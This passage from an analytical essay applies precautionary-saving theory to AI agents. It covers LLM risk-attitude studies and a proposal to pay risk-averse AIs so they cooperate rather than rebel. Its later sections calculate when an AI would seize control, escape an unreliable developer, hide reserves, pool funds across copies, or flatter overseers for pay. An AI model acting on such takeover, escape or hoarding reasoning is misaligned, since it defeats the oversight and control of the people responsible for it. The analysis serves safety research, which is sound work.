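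Choukhmane and colleagues reasonably consider this consistent with a precautionary motive. But a recession also lowers a person's expected income, and the simulation can't separate saving for that reason from saving against uncertainty.

Much of the recommended wealth also seems to come from patience. The researchers looked for the CRRA agent whose behaviour best matched the advice, and found one with γ = 5.3 and a beta of 1.034, so it gives next year's utility more weight than this year's. If savings earned 2%, it would want its consumption to grow by about 1% a year even if its future were certain, so it would save when young without any risk to prepare for. Its relative prudence is 6.3, but under CRRA this is always γ + 1, so it isn't a separate measure of prudence. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar results.

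The advice also makes poor use of the reserve. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the recommended spending fell by about as much, even for people with enough savings to avoid the cut. Someone with a year's income in the bank could cover six months of half pay with a quarter of those savings. In the standard life-cycle model, spending barely falls after a job loss because people draw on the reserve to replace lost income.

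How people asked was part of the problem. With a structured prompt that gave full financial details and mentioned life-cycle planning, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster, and the estimated beta dropped to 0.99. GPT-5.2 also relied heavily on rules of thumb. About 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended in retirement were at or below 4% of assets, a limit financial advisers often use. A model could similarly learn to recommend an emergency fund by repeating common advice without weighing any risk.

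### Choices between gambles

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described only by its expected return and standard deviation. For example, one investment might have an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% and 20%. All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees. They ranked the investments consistently and almost never preferred one that was worse on both measures. But reordering the options or adding a clearly worse third one could change how strongly a model favoured an option.

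Menus of this kind can't reveal prudence. For moderate risks, the expected utility of a gamble with mean m and variance σ² is approximately

u(m) + ½σ²u''(m) + (k/6)u'''(m)

where k is the average of the cubed deviations from the mean. Prudence depends on u''', which affects the choice only through k, and the menu doesn't give k. Eeckhoudt and Schlesinger's two lotteries show what is missing. Their averages and variances are equal, so a menu would describe them identically. But k is 75,000 for the lottery that keeps the loss and the coin flip apart and −75,000 for the one that combines them, which is why the logarithmic agent values them so differently. Buchanan and Foster also assume a quadratic utility function when they estimate risk aversion, which rules out prudence from the start.

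A newer benchmark describes its gambles fully but still can't measure prudence. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with equal chances of paying a larger or a smaller amount, and varied the sure amount to find where each model switched. The payoffs included money, tokens in a game and GPU cores, the processors that run AI models.

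A single switching point between a gamble and a sure amount doesn't show whether a model would save against uncertainty. Suppose a model values an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing the same as a sure 8 tokens. So would a CARA agent with α = 0.041 and a quadratic agent with utility c − c²/68. But if each agent had 10 tokens today and an even chance of 20 or nothing tomorrow, the CARA agent would save 1 token and the quadratic agent would save none.

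The benchmark does show that newer models are mostly close to risk-neutral. For the full-size OpenAI models, the switching point in this gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. (A risk-neutral model offered whole numbers of tokens would switch between 9 and 10.) Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more likely to calculate the expected value and choose the larger number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception, with more risk aversion and more sensitivity to context. Its answers also varied more with the format of the question. (The paper's text calls it more stable than the others, but the figures show the opposite.)

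If the newer models treated their own budgets as they treat these gambles, a riskier budget would not change how much they saved, unless they were in danger of running out. But Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict how it acts as an agent.

Another reason not to infer a utility function from such choices is that models can make human-like decisions about risk without the mechanisms that produce them in people. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, using the St. Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected value but which people will pay only a little to play. A model's low bid might therefore not come from diminishing returns.

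*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared six models as they flew a simulated drone, assessed patients and invested money. Five of the six ranked in nearly the same place from boldest to most cautious in all three tasks. This suggests that caution is a fairly stable trait of a model, but a cautious model would not necessarily save more when its future is more uncertain.

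Hao and Xie (2025), in *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, came closer to the saving problem by asking five models to divide consumption between two periods. One version gave the models an explicit utility function, and the other had them rely on intuition. The explicit version mainly tests whether a model can do the mathematics, much as Duffy and Orland's experiment did for students. The intuitive version could reveal prudence if the experimenter also varied the risk to second-period income.

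### Agents that learn to save by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Economists have trained such programs on household saving problems, using the utility of each period's consumption as the reward. The researcher therefore decides how prudent the agent should be, and the experiment tests whether the agent can learn to build the reserve that is optimal for that level of prudence.

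Agents that start with no knowledge often fail to learn how much to save. Kuriksha (2021), in *An Economy of Neural Networks*, simulated agents with uncertain earnings and no ability to borrow, much like the households in Aiyagari's model. Many got stuck saving nothing or far too much, and some never learned to respond to changes in their income. Their mistakes reduced their welfare by as much as losing about a tenth of their consumption would. In *Learning from zero* (2021), how much an agent saved depended on how much it experimented with new actions. The agent that experimented least consumed almost everything it had each period, and the one that experimented most invested almost everything. The households in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also went through a stage of training in which they had not yet learned to accumulate capital.

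The value of a reserve is hard to learn because a reserve helps only when something goes wrong. The agent whose deliveries have a 1% chance each day of stopping for good has a 60% chance of seeing no interruption in its first 50 days. If it learned only from its own experience, every unit it saved would look wasted until the first interruption. More experience helps. Kuriksha found that agents with favourable settings and sufficiently varied experience came very close to the best policy, but noted that in some other studies this took hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

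The agents in Kaplowitz (2026), *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, start with the correct policy and an accurate estimate of the value of their savings, which they revise in response to what happens over 50 quarters. Agents with more past unemployment saved more than others with the same current income and assets, because bad experiences had distorted their estimates of what savings were worth. They had not learned anything about the odds of unemployment, since the agents don't form beliefs about those odds. In long simulations, the agents appeared to drift back towards the correct policy.

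These agents therefore keep a precautionary reserve they started with, and temporarily hold too much after bad luck. Kaplowitz designed them to explain the behaviour of people, who also seem to save more for years after losing a job. The agents are much simpler than language models, which learn about shortages from text as well as from rewards, so the results mainly show that rewarding an agent for prudence does not guarantee it will learn to save the right amount.

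### Reserves held while working

Simulated supply chains are closer to the case of an AI agent holding a reserve while doing a job. In *A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, language models managed inventory over many rounds, and some were told to be risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. Those told to be risk-averse tended to hold as much stock as possible. Models given no instructions about risk focused on profit about as much as the risk-neutral and risk-seeking ones did.

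So the models could stockpile when asked to be cautious, but apparently didn't do so by default. The large stocks aren't evidence of prudence, because an agent without prudence may also hold a large stock, as with the tank of unknown size. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) also had language models run a supply chain and found that they were short-sighted, which would tend to make reserves smaller.

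The survival bandit experiment doesn't help here, because the game let models choose only how to earn money, not how much to keep.

Records of ordinary work would not settle the question either. An agent that stops with half its token budget unused may have finished the job. (Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and developers use them to measure and limit its work.) If unused tokens expire when the task ends, R is zero and the agent has no reason to save any. An agent that works sparingly throughout a long task might be rationing its budget, or it might have learned in training that short answers score better. To identify a reserve, one needs to know how much the agent would have kept if its future budget had been certain.

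### Training a model's attitude to risk

Developers can change how a model treats gambles by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model to several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched those levels. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* tested targets based on CRRA, CARA and prospect theory, which treats losses differently from gains. Fine-tuning worked for these targets, but putting examples in the prompt did not.

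Whether a risk-averse model does precautionary saving depends on its target utility function. Buchanan and Foster's target is quadratic, so a model that matched it exactly would be risk-averse but would not save more when its budget became riskier. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends CARA, which also makes an agent prudent, so a model that matched it would save more.

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose as a CARA agent would when the stakes were low. They then had it choose between a safe option, labelled "Cooperate", and a riskier one with an astronomically large payoff.

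| Training on low-stakes gambles | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Worked examples of the right answer | about 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options are tied | about 70% |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |

The largest test stakes differed from the training stakes by as much as 98 orders of magnitude, so choosing the safe option 70% of the time is impressive. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that fails to do so about three times in ten is not a reliable safeguard.

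In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing the desired character instead of training on gambles. They wrote first-person statements, such as one saying that the model is risk-averse about the money and computing power it controls, along with the formula for CARA utility with α = 0.01. One copy of the model read these statements and acted as a teacher. A second copy answered questions without seeing them, and training moved its answers towards those the teacher would have given.

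In two Gemma models from Google, the preference carried over strongly to gambles over GPU hours, and more weakly to lives saved and to money for someone else. Two Qwen models learned less from the training overall, but performed well when the question format changed. The best versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time across four kinds of changed question, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on gambles directly.

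One of the new formats asked the model to allocate a budget instead of choosing from a menu. Models trained directly on gambles often put the whole budget into the risky option. They had learned which answer to pick from a list, but not to hold some of the budget back. The larger Gemma model with character training was instead too cautious on every question where the two options were nearly equal in value. It had apparently learned to favour safety without learning the exact utility curve, whose shape determines prudence.

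All four models' answers to a standard set of questions also shifted towards preferring immediate rewards. If this carried over to their behaviour, it could hide precautionary saving. The CARA agent that saved 6.0 units against the gamble between 150 and 50 would save only 0.7 if beta were 0.9. But with the same beta and a certain income tomorrow, it would borrow 5.3, so uncertainty still adds 6.0 units to its saving.

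### A direct test of prudence

*Risk-Averse AIs* urges companies to begin by measuring how risk-averse their models already are. With little extra work, they could also measure prudence by giving the same models Noussair and colleagues' lottery questions. Asking several versions of each question, with different amounts and orderings, would show whether a model's answers were consistent. But these would still be test questions, and a model might answer them by recalling what textbooks recommend.

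A better test would give the model a real budget for two rounds of work. For example, it could have 120,000 tokens for the first round and receive 80,000 on average for the second, with unused tokens carrying over. The experimenter would make the second budget riskier without changing its average, and record how many tokens the model saves from the first. Extra tokens must help in both rounds, but each must help less than the one before. The table shows how many thousand tokens different agents would save if both rounds mattered equally. The CARA agent has α = 0.01 per thousand tokens, and the last column is for an agent that assumes it will receive the smaller second-round budget.

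| Second budget (thousands) | Logarithmic | CARA | Quadratic | Cubic | Plans for the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 for certain | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 105 or 55, equal chances | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20 | 18.4 | 32.5 |
| 130 or 30, equal chances | 31.2 | 26.0 | 20 | 13.8 | 45 |
| 155 or 5, equal chances | 42.9 | 32.9 | 20 | 5.9 | 57.5 |

The first budget is larger so that every agent keeps some tokens even when the future is certain. Otherwise, an imprudent agent, which wants to keep less under uncertainty, could keep nothing in both cases because it can't borrow, and would look the same as an agent that doesn't respond to uncertainty.

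Testing agents at several levels of risk helps distinguish prudence from pessimism. When the spread doubles from 25,000 to 50,000 tokens either side of the average, the logarithmic agent's precautionary saving nearly quadruples, from 3,000 to 11,200, because it is roughly proportional to the variance. The agent that plans for the worst only doubles the extra amount it keeps.

A model that always keeps a fixed share of its budget would look like the quadratic agent in this table. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could also lower the certain second budget to 60,000. All five agents would then keep 30,000, while the fixed-share model would keep the same amount as before.

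What the test measures also depends on the goal the model is given. Scoring each round by the logarithm of the tokens used productively tests whether the model can work out the right reserve. If the instructions only ask it to do both jobs well, the test shows its default behavior, but the experimenter must first measure how much extra tokens improve the work, since sharply falling returns could themselves create a reason to save.

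The wording should be the same in every condition, with the certain budget written as "80 or 80", because words like "risk" and "uncertain" might prompt a model to repeat standard advice about emergency funds. The experimenter would also need to repeat each condition many times. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same request five times, the standard deviation of its recommended annual spending was typically $3,220. If the number of tokens kept back varied by 15,000 between identical runs, the experimenter would need about 28 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the logarithmic agent's response to a second budget of 130,000 or 30,000, and about 98 for the CARA agent's.

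## Would an AI with sharply diminishing returns build up reserves?

Until someone runs a test like this on a real model, the case for expecting AIs to hold reserves rests mostly on argument. The argument has five premises:

1. The AI acts roughly as an expected-utility maximizer.
2. It uses resources over time, and at each date further resources help it less.
3. It is prudent.
4. Its future supply is uncertain, and nobody insures it against a shortfall.
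5. It expects to survive and to keep what it saves.

If all five hold, the AI does some precautionary saving. But an impatient AI might respond only by borrowing less, and a patient one might hold a reserve too small to matter.

### Do the premises hold?

Whether an AI acts like an expected-utility maximizer depends partly on its training. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found that reasoning models tend to choose rationally between gambles, regardless of the order of the options or whether the wording stresses gains or losses. Conversational models were much less consistent, and they treated a gamble differently when they saw past outcomes instead of stated odds. That matters for saving because an AI would mostly learn from experience how reliable its supply is. An AI that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximizer could still hold a reserve, perhaps because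 it gives bad outcomes too much weight, but the theory would no longer predict how much.

The second premise fails for an AI that cares only about a running total. Suppose its utility is the logarithm of the number of paperclips it ever makes. It has material for 100 today and will receive enough for either 150 or 50 more tomorrow. It will make 250 or 150 paperclips in total whether it uses today's material today or tomorrow, so the uncertainty gives it no reason to save. If there is even a small chance that someone will take its store overnight, it should use everything today. The logarithmic agent of the earlier sections saves 11.24 units from the same position because it has a separate use for resources on each day.

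Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, calls this kind of early spending "banking" and thinks almost all goals allow it. Even an AI that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could try launching some into space now instead of holding a reserve. But it is hard to see how an AI could bank a goal like keeping a service running, or following instructions that nobody has given yet. AI companies currently aim for something like constrained instruction-following, so the second premise could well hold for the AIs they build.

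Prudence is harder to check. AIs may become risk-averse without anyone aiming for it. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models in *AI as Decision-Maker* and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. But risk aversion doesn't imply prudence, and an AI without prudence would probably save more only if it couldn't borrow or planned for the worst case.

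Training an AI towards a prudent utility function would make the third premise more likely to hold, but only to the extent that the training works. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to grade answers, and it rated the correctly risk-averse reasoning higher in 99.6% of comparisons. Their models' own choices were much less reliable, so recognizing the right degree of caution seems easier than acting on it.

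The last two premises depend more on the AI's circumstances than on its preferences. If an AI knows its budget in advance, its supply isn't uncertain. If the developer tops up the budget whenever it runs short, the AI is already insured. Unused compute often expires or goes back to whoever paid for it. An AI that expects a new version to replace it next month has little use for a reserve, unless its successor will share its goals. So at least one of these premises is probably false for most of today's AIs. That would change if AIs ran businesses for years, held their own accounts or earned wages.

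### Paying AIs to cooperate

In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and William MacAskill propose that companies pay wages to their AIs and train them towards CARA utility over resources. The training would be a failsafe in case an AI turned out misaligned, with goals its developers didn't intend. A risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would cooperate only in return for more than half the universe, while a sufficiently risk-averse AI would accept far less.

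Their main example uses the utility function from the first section, u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w). If the AI rebels, it has a 50% chance of gaining an enormous amount and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it x dollars as promised and a 49% chance that they will pay nothing. Its utility can't exceed 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth more if

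0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires an offer of about $394. An AI that was 90% sure of being paid would accept about $81.

The $394 is the present value of all the AI's future pay, or about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying tens, hundreds or even thousands of times more, partly as a margin for error and partly because AIs may have interests that count morally. Paying an AI could also be affordable even if it were much less risk-averse. With α = 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI would be almost risk-neutral for stakes of $1,000, and the offer would have to be about $3.94 million.

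They recommend CARA because it is bounded and because a CARA agent's attitude to a given gamble doesn't depend on its wealth. The AI wouldn't become bolder as it got richer, and trainers could work out the right choice without knowing what else it owned or expected to receive. But its motive to save as a precaution wouldn't weaken as it got richer.

### Ignoring a risk and saving against it

A CARA agent ignores independent background risks when it chooses between gambles, but it saves more when its future income is risky. These facts are consistent because they concern different comparisons.

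The gap between the agent's utility and its maximum of 1 is exp(−αw). For a gamble X and an independent background risk B, the expected gap is

E[exp(−α(X + B))] = E[exp(−αX)] × E[exp(−αB)]

The background risk multiplies the gap by the same factor for every gamble on offer, so it doesn't change which gamble is best.

A saving decision compares two dates instead. If the agent gets utility separately from what it uses at each date, and there is no interest or discounting, it chooses s to make the total gap as small as possible:

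exp(−α(y₀ − s)) + E[exp(−α(y₁ + s))]

A risk to y₁ multiplies only the second term. With α = 0.01, an even chance of gaining or losing $100 multiplies it by 1.54. The gap at the later date then matters more, so the agent moves resources to that date.

In Thornley and MacAskill's proposal, however, w is the AI's net worth plus the present value of its future pay. Moving a dollar from today to tomorrow leaves that total unchanged, so uncertain pay gives an AI with exactly this utility function no reason to build up a reserve, just like the paperclip maker that counts only its total. The AI has a precautionary motive only if it also cares about how much it can use at each date.

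### How much would a CARA agent save?

Thornley and MacAskill don't calculate this, but Kimball's premium gives an answer if the AI has their utility function separately at each of two dates. The premium for a risk e is then

ψ = (1/α) × ln E[exp(−αe)]

Without interest or discounting, the AI spreads this imaginary loss evenly over the two dates, so its saving rises by half the premium. The table uses α = 0.01 and compares a normally distributed risk with a coin flip that has the same standard deviation.

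| Standard deviation | Premium, normal risk | Extra saving | Premium, coin flip | Extra saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.50 | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| $100 | $50 | $25 | $43 | $22 |
| $1,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $931 | $465 |

The results for $1,000 differ so much because of very unlikely losses. The premium can't exceed the worst possible loss, which is $1,000 for the coin flip, but a normally distributed risk has no worst loss. Almost all of the $5,000 premium comes from outcomes about $10,000 below average, which have a chance of less than one in 10²². The coin flip is the better guide because a real AI's supply can't fall below zero, and the $5,000 figure would apply only to an AI that could run up large debts.

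At the minimum wage of 10 cents a day, the reserve would be tiny. The AI earns about $39 a year. If next year's pay is equally likely to be double that or nothing, the AI saves an extra $3.80. If it also thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that someone will take its whole reserve, it saves nothing.

Higher pay changes this if the uncertainty grows with it. Suppose the AI earns 100 times as much, or about $3,940 a year, and again faces double or nothing. It now saves about $1,935, nearly half its pay instead of a tenth. The difference could be greater over many years. As explained earlier, a CARA agent accumulates without limit if permanent shocks to its income are large enough to outweigh its impatience. If the AI discounts at 10% a year and its savings earn no interest, the shocks need a standard deviation of about $44 a year. That is more than a year's pay at the minimum wage but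 only about 1% of the higher wage. Paying an AI far more than necessary could therefore give it a reason to keep saving forever.

However, the AI would gain almost no utility from saving. An AI that uses $3,940 a year is within 10⁻¹⁷ of its maximum utility for the year, so even a tiny chance that its developers would shut it down for hoarding would outweigh the benefit. The motive would matter only if saving had almost no downside. Thornley and MacAskill point out that small differences in utility don't imply weak motivation, because utility describes only preferences between gambles. They suggest training AIs to work as hard for a dollar when rich as when poor, so that well-paid AIs stay useful. An AI with that trait might also keep saving.

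### From a reserve to a bid for control

Thornley and MacAskill consider the worry that paid AIs will save up and gradually take control of civilization. They reply that the small sums involved would hardly help, since AIs will probably be running companies and advising leaders anyway. They compare paying AIs to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine, which barely helps them stage a coup but may make them much less eager to try. Humans would also probably shut down an AI that used its money suspiciously.

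They also reply that a very risk-averse AI would hardly invest in risky assets. Suppose shares earn 5 percentage points a year more than a safe asset on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 would hold only about $125 in shares, whether it had $1,000 or $1 million. Prudence would also discourage risky investments, because a reserve is useful only if it is still there in a bad year. So the AI couldn't grow rich through such investments, but it could still accumulate wages in a safe account.

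Training for risk aversion may not make an AI seek less wealth or power, though. When Dhoot and colleagues trained four models to be risk-averse, the models' answers to questions about seeking wealth changed little, and their answers about seeking power changed only modestly.

A reserve might also affect whether the AI rebels. Suppose the AI in the main example has already saved $394. If it would keep this money even after a failed rebellion, it still rebels if its chance of success is above about 50%, because a CARA agent's choices don't depend on its wealth. But if humans would confiscate the money after a failed rebellion, it rebels only if its chance of success is above 99%. The threshold is higher because the AI would be risking money it is sure of, as well as future pay it was never sure of. A visible reserve could therefore work as a security deposit. A hidden one would do nothing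 to restrain a CARA agent and would make a CRRA agent bolder. This assumes that the AI can't use the money to improve its chance of success.

#### When seizing control is nearly safe

Risk aversion discourages rebellion only when rebellion is risky. The table shows how likely success must be before an AI with no reserve chooses to rebel.

| AI's confidence that it will be paid | Pay worth $100 | Pay worth $394 | Pay worth $800 |
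|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 32.2% | 50.0% | 51.0% |
| 90% | 56.9% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 62.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 63.2% | 98.1% | 99.97% |

In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley gave the last figure as a reason to expect that well-paid AIs would almost never rebel. But that figure holds only if the AI is certain it will be paid. Paying more than a few hundred dollars hardly raises the threshold, which can never exceed the AI's confidence that it will be paid.

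The proposal therefore can't restrain an AI that is nearly certain to succeed in taking over, as Thornley and MacAskill accept. They hope that humans can first pay weaker AIs to reveal any misalignment and help align their successors. Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher who commented on *Risk-Averse AIs*, worries that even an AI whose wants take few resources to satisfy would eventually find takeover the most reliable way to satisfy them. He thinks the proposal could be a good backup plan for AIs with less than roughly an 80% chance of taking over, if people expect misalignment and can't pause development.

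Another critic argued that cautious AIs might wait until they were more likely to win. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether the scheme would also remove "warning shots", failed rebellions that might alert people to the danger. The reply was that an AI paid to prove its own misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. That would help if people believed the evidence, but a failed takeover would probably convince more of them.

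#### Seizing control as a precaution

A risk-averse AI might also seize control because it fears a catastrophe rather than because it wants more. Thornley and MacAskill give the example of an AI that likes blue paperclips, hates red ones, and faces a 20% chance of a catastrophe that creates 2,000 red paperclips. A successful rebellion would prevent the catastrophe, and rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so rebelling cuts the risk to 10%. Even so, the AI narrowly prefers cooperating for $394 to rebelling.

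This is because the AI's pay can buy 394 blue paperclips, which make the catastrophe only about a fiftieth as bad. If the AI cooperates, it has a 10.2% chance of facing the catastrophe with its pay and a 9.8% chance of facing it without that pay. The AI cares mainly about avoiding an unmitigated catastrophe, and cooperating makes that slightly less likely.

This works only if the AI can still spend its pay when the catastrophe happens, or has already spent it on something that will last. So the same reasoning that discourages rebellion gives the AI a precautionary reason to keep a reserve.

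Thornley and MacAskill also consider an AI that seizes control to make the distant future less variable. When an AI spends its wages on paperclips, it slightly affects people's lives, and those small effects could change paperclip production centuries later in ways it can't predict. If it controlled the world, this uncertainty would mostly disappear. Suppose a successful rebellion would produce 1,000 extra paperclips. Without the long-run uncertainty, the AI would cooperate for enough money to make 392.95 paperclips. With the uncertainty, however large, enough money to make 393.18 would suffice.

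The difference is so small because a failed rebellion leaves the AI as exposed to the uncertainty as cooperation does. The uncertainty multiplies the gap in utility by the same factor after a failed rebellion and after cooperation, whether or not the AI is paid. When this factor is very large, the AI cares almost only about avoiding the worst of these outcomes, so it compares a 50% chance of failing with a 49% chance of not being paid. But this reply, like the previous one, assumes that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

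#### A developer that might fail

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and decision theory, raised a more difficult problem in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*. The AI depends on its developer for both pay and protection, and the developer could fail through human error, institutional decay or a change in politics. The longer the AI stays, the more likely it is to experience such a failure, whereas an escape attempt is a one-time risk, so an AI might eventually decide that escaping was safer.

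Thornley replied that a very risk-averse AI behaves as if it were short-sighted, because it cares about its next $400 and hardly at all about anything beyond that. At $10 a day, it earns $400 in 40 days. If the developer has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of failure within those 40 days is only about 0.1%.

This reply works for an AI that cares about its total wealth, but not for one that values what it can use each year, because having plenty this year doesn't meet next year's needs. In the earlier example with a beta of 0.97, a future with a 1% yearly risk of termination was worth 25.2 units of utility and a safe one 33.3. If losing its supply is as bad for the AI as termination, and escaping would remove the risk, it would try to escape even with a 24% chance of failure. So the assumption that gives an AI a precautionary reason to save also gives it a stronger reason to escape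 from an unreliable supplier.

#### Rivals and thresholds

Wei Dai also questioned whether returns would diminish at all in a conflict. If the winner of a war takes everything, resources are almost worthless until an AI has nearly enough to win, and then each further unit becomes extremely valuable. Thornley agreed that an AI in this position would care only about winning, but thought the position unlikely. He argued that the AI would be risk-averse again if there were even a small chance that modest resources could make a defeat less bad.

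Another commenter objected that risk aversion can increase power-seeking. An AI that becomes capable of seizing control may reason that other AIs will soon be able to do the same. Waiting is then risky too, so a cautious AI might act first. This is a version of the reserve race between rivals in which each side tries to secure control rather than reserves. Payment would still help if the AI expected to be paid regardless of what its rivals did, but a developer can't easily promise that.

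### Many copies

A developer may run thousands of copies of one AI, and the copies might care about one another's resources. Thornley and MacAskill note that if each copy cares equally about every copy's resources, paying one copy is enough to keep them all from rebelling. If each cares only about its own resources, every copy needs its own wage. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every copy to be safe.

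A million copies of an AI earning $10 a day each would receive $3.65 billion a year in total. If they saved a tenth of it and acted together, they would add $365 million a year to a common fund, even though no single copy had much.

How much the copies would save depends on whether their risks are separate. Suppose there are 100 copies with α = 0.01, and each faces an even chance of receiving $100 more or $100 less than average at the later date. The table shows the extra saving per copy.

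| What each copy cares about | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Its own use, without pooling | $21.70 | $21.70 |
| Its own use, with income pooled and divided equally | $0.25 | $21.70 |
| The group's total use at each date | $21.70 | $49.70 |

If the copies face separate risks, pooling their resources nearly eliminates the need for reserves. But copies that depend on the same developer mostly share the same risks, so pooling wouldn't help them much. If each copy cares about the whole group, a shared risk makes it save almost as much as if the bad outcome were certain.

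### Guaranteeing an AI's supply

Developers could also remove the reason for saving by guaranteeing the AI's future supply. This would be a form of insurance, and insurance seems to reduce people's reserves too. It would probably be a small expense for a developer. Even a partial guarantee could greatly reduce saving. If it cut the possible gain or loss from $100 to $50, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 would save an extra $6 instead of about $22. If the guarantee only topped up the AI's existing holdings to a fixed minimum, it could make saving pointless, as the welfare programme did in the earlier example.

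A guarantee of future resources would keep the AI from saving only if the AI believed it almost completely. Suppose an AI with CARA utility (α = 0.01) has $1,000 now and a promise of another $1,000 later. If it were certain of the promise, it would save nothing. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of receiving nothing, it saves $270, and even with a 0.1% chance it saves $157. A logarithmic agent with 1% doubt would save only about $70. The CARA agent saves more because having nothing would be so much worse for it than having a few hundred dollars. The sharply diminishing returns that make small payments effective also make the AI react strongly to slight distrust.

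Thornley and MacAskill suggest several ways to build AIs' trust, including a long record of paying them, a charitable trust legally required to meet their reasonable requests, and a right for AIs to own property and make contracts. A charitable trust that held money outside the company might reassure an AI more than a company's promise would, because it could survive the company's failure. But developers control almost everything an AI sees, so the AI may struggle to verify that any of these arrangements exist.

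Some work may also require delayed payment. Steven Byrnes, another critic in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, considered an AI that helps humans align a much more powerful successor. If humans pay the AI whenever they accept its advice, its best strategy is to tell them what they want to hear. Thornley proposed paying the AI a regular wage whether or not humans accept its advice, and a bonus years later when they can judge the results. But the bonus is risky future income because it depends on what humans think years from now, so it gives the AI a reason to save part of its wage.

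A reliable guarantee would also make escape less attractive. In the example of the developer that might fail, the AI would accept up to a 24% chance of a failed escape when its supply had a 1% chance of ending each year. If a guarantee reduced that yearly risk to 0.1%, the AI would accept only up to about a 3% chance of failure.
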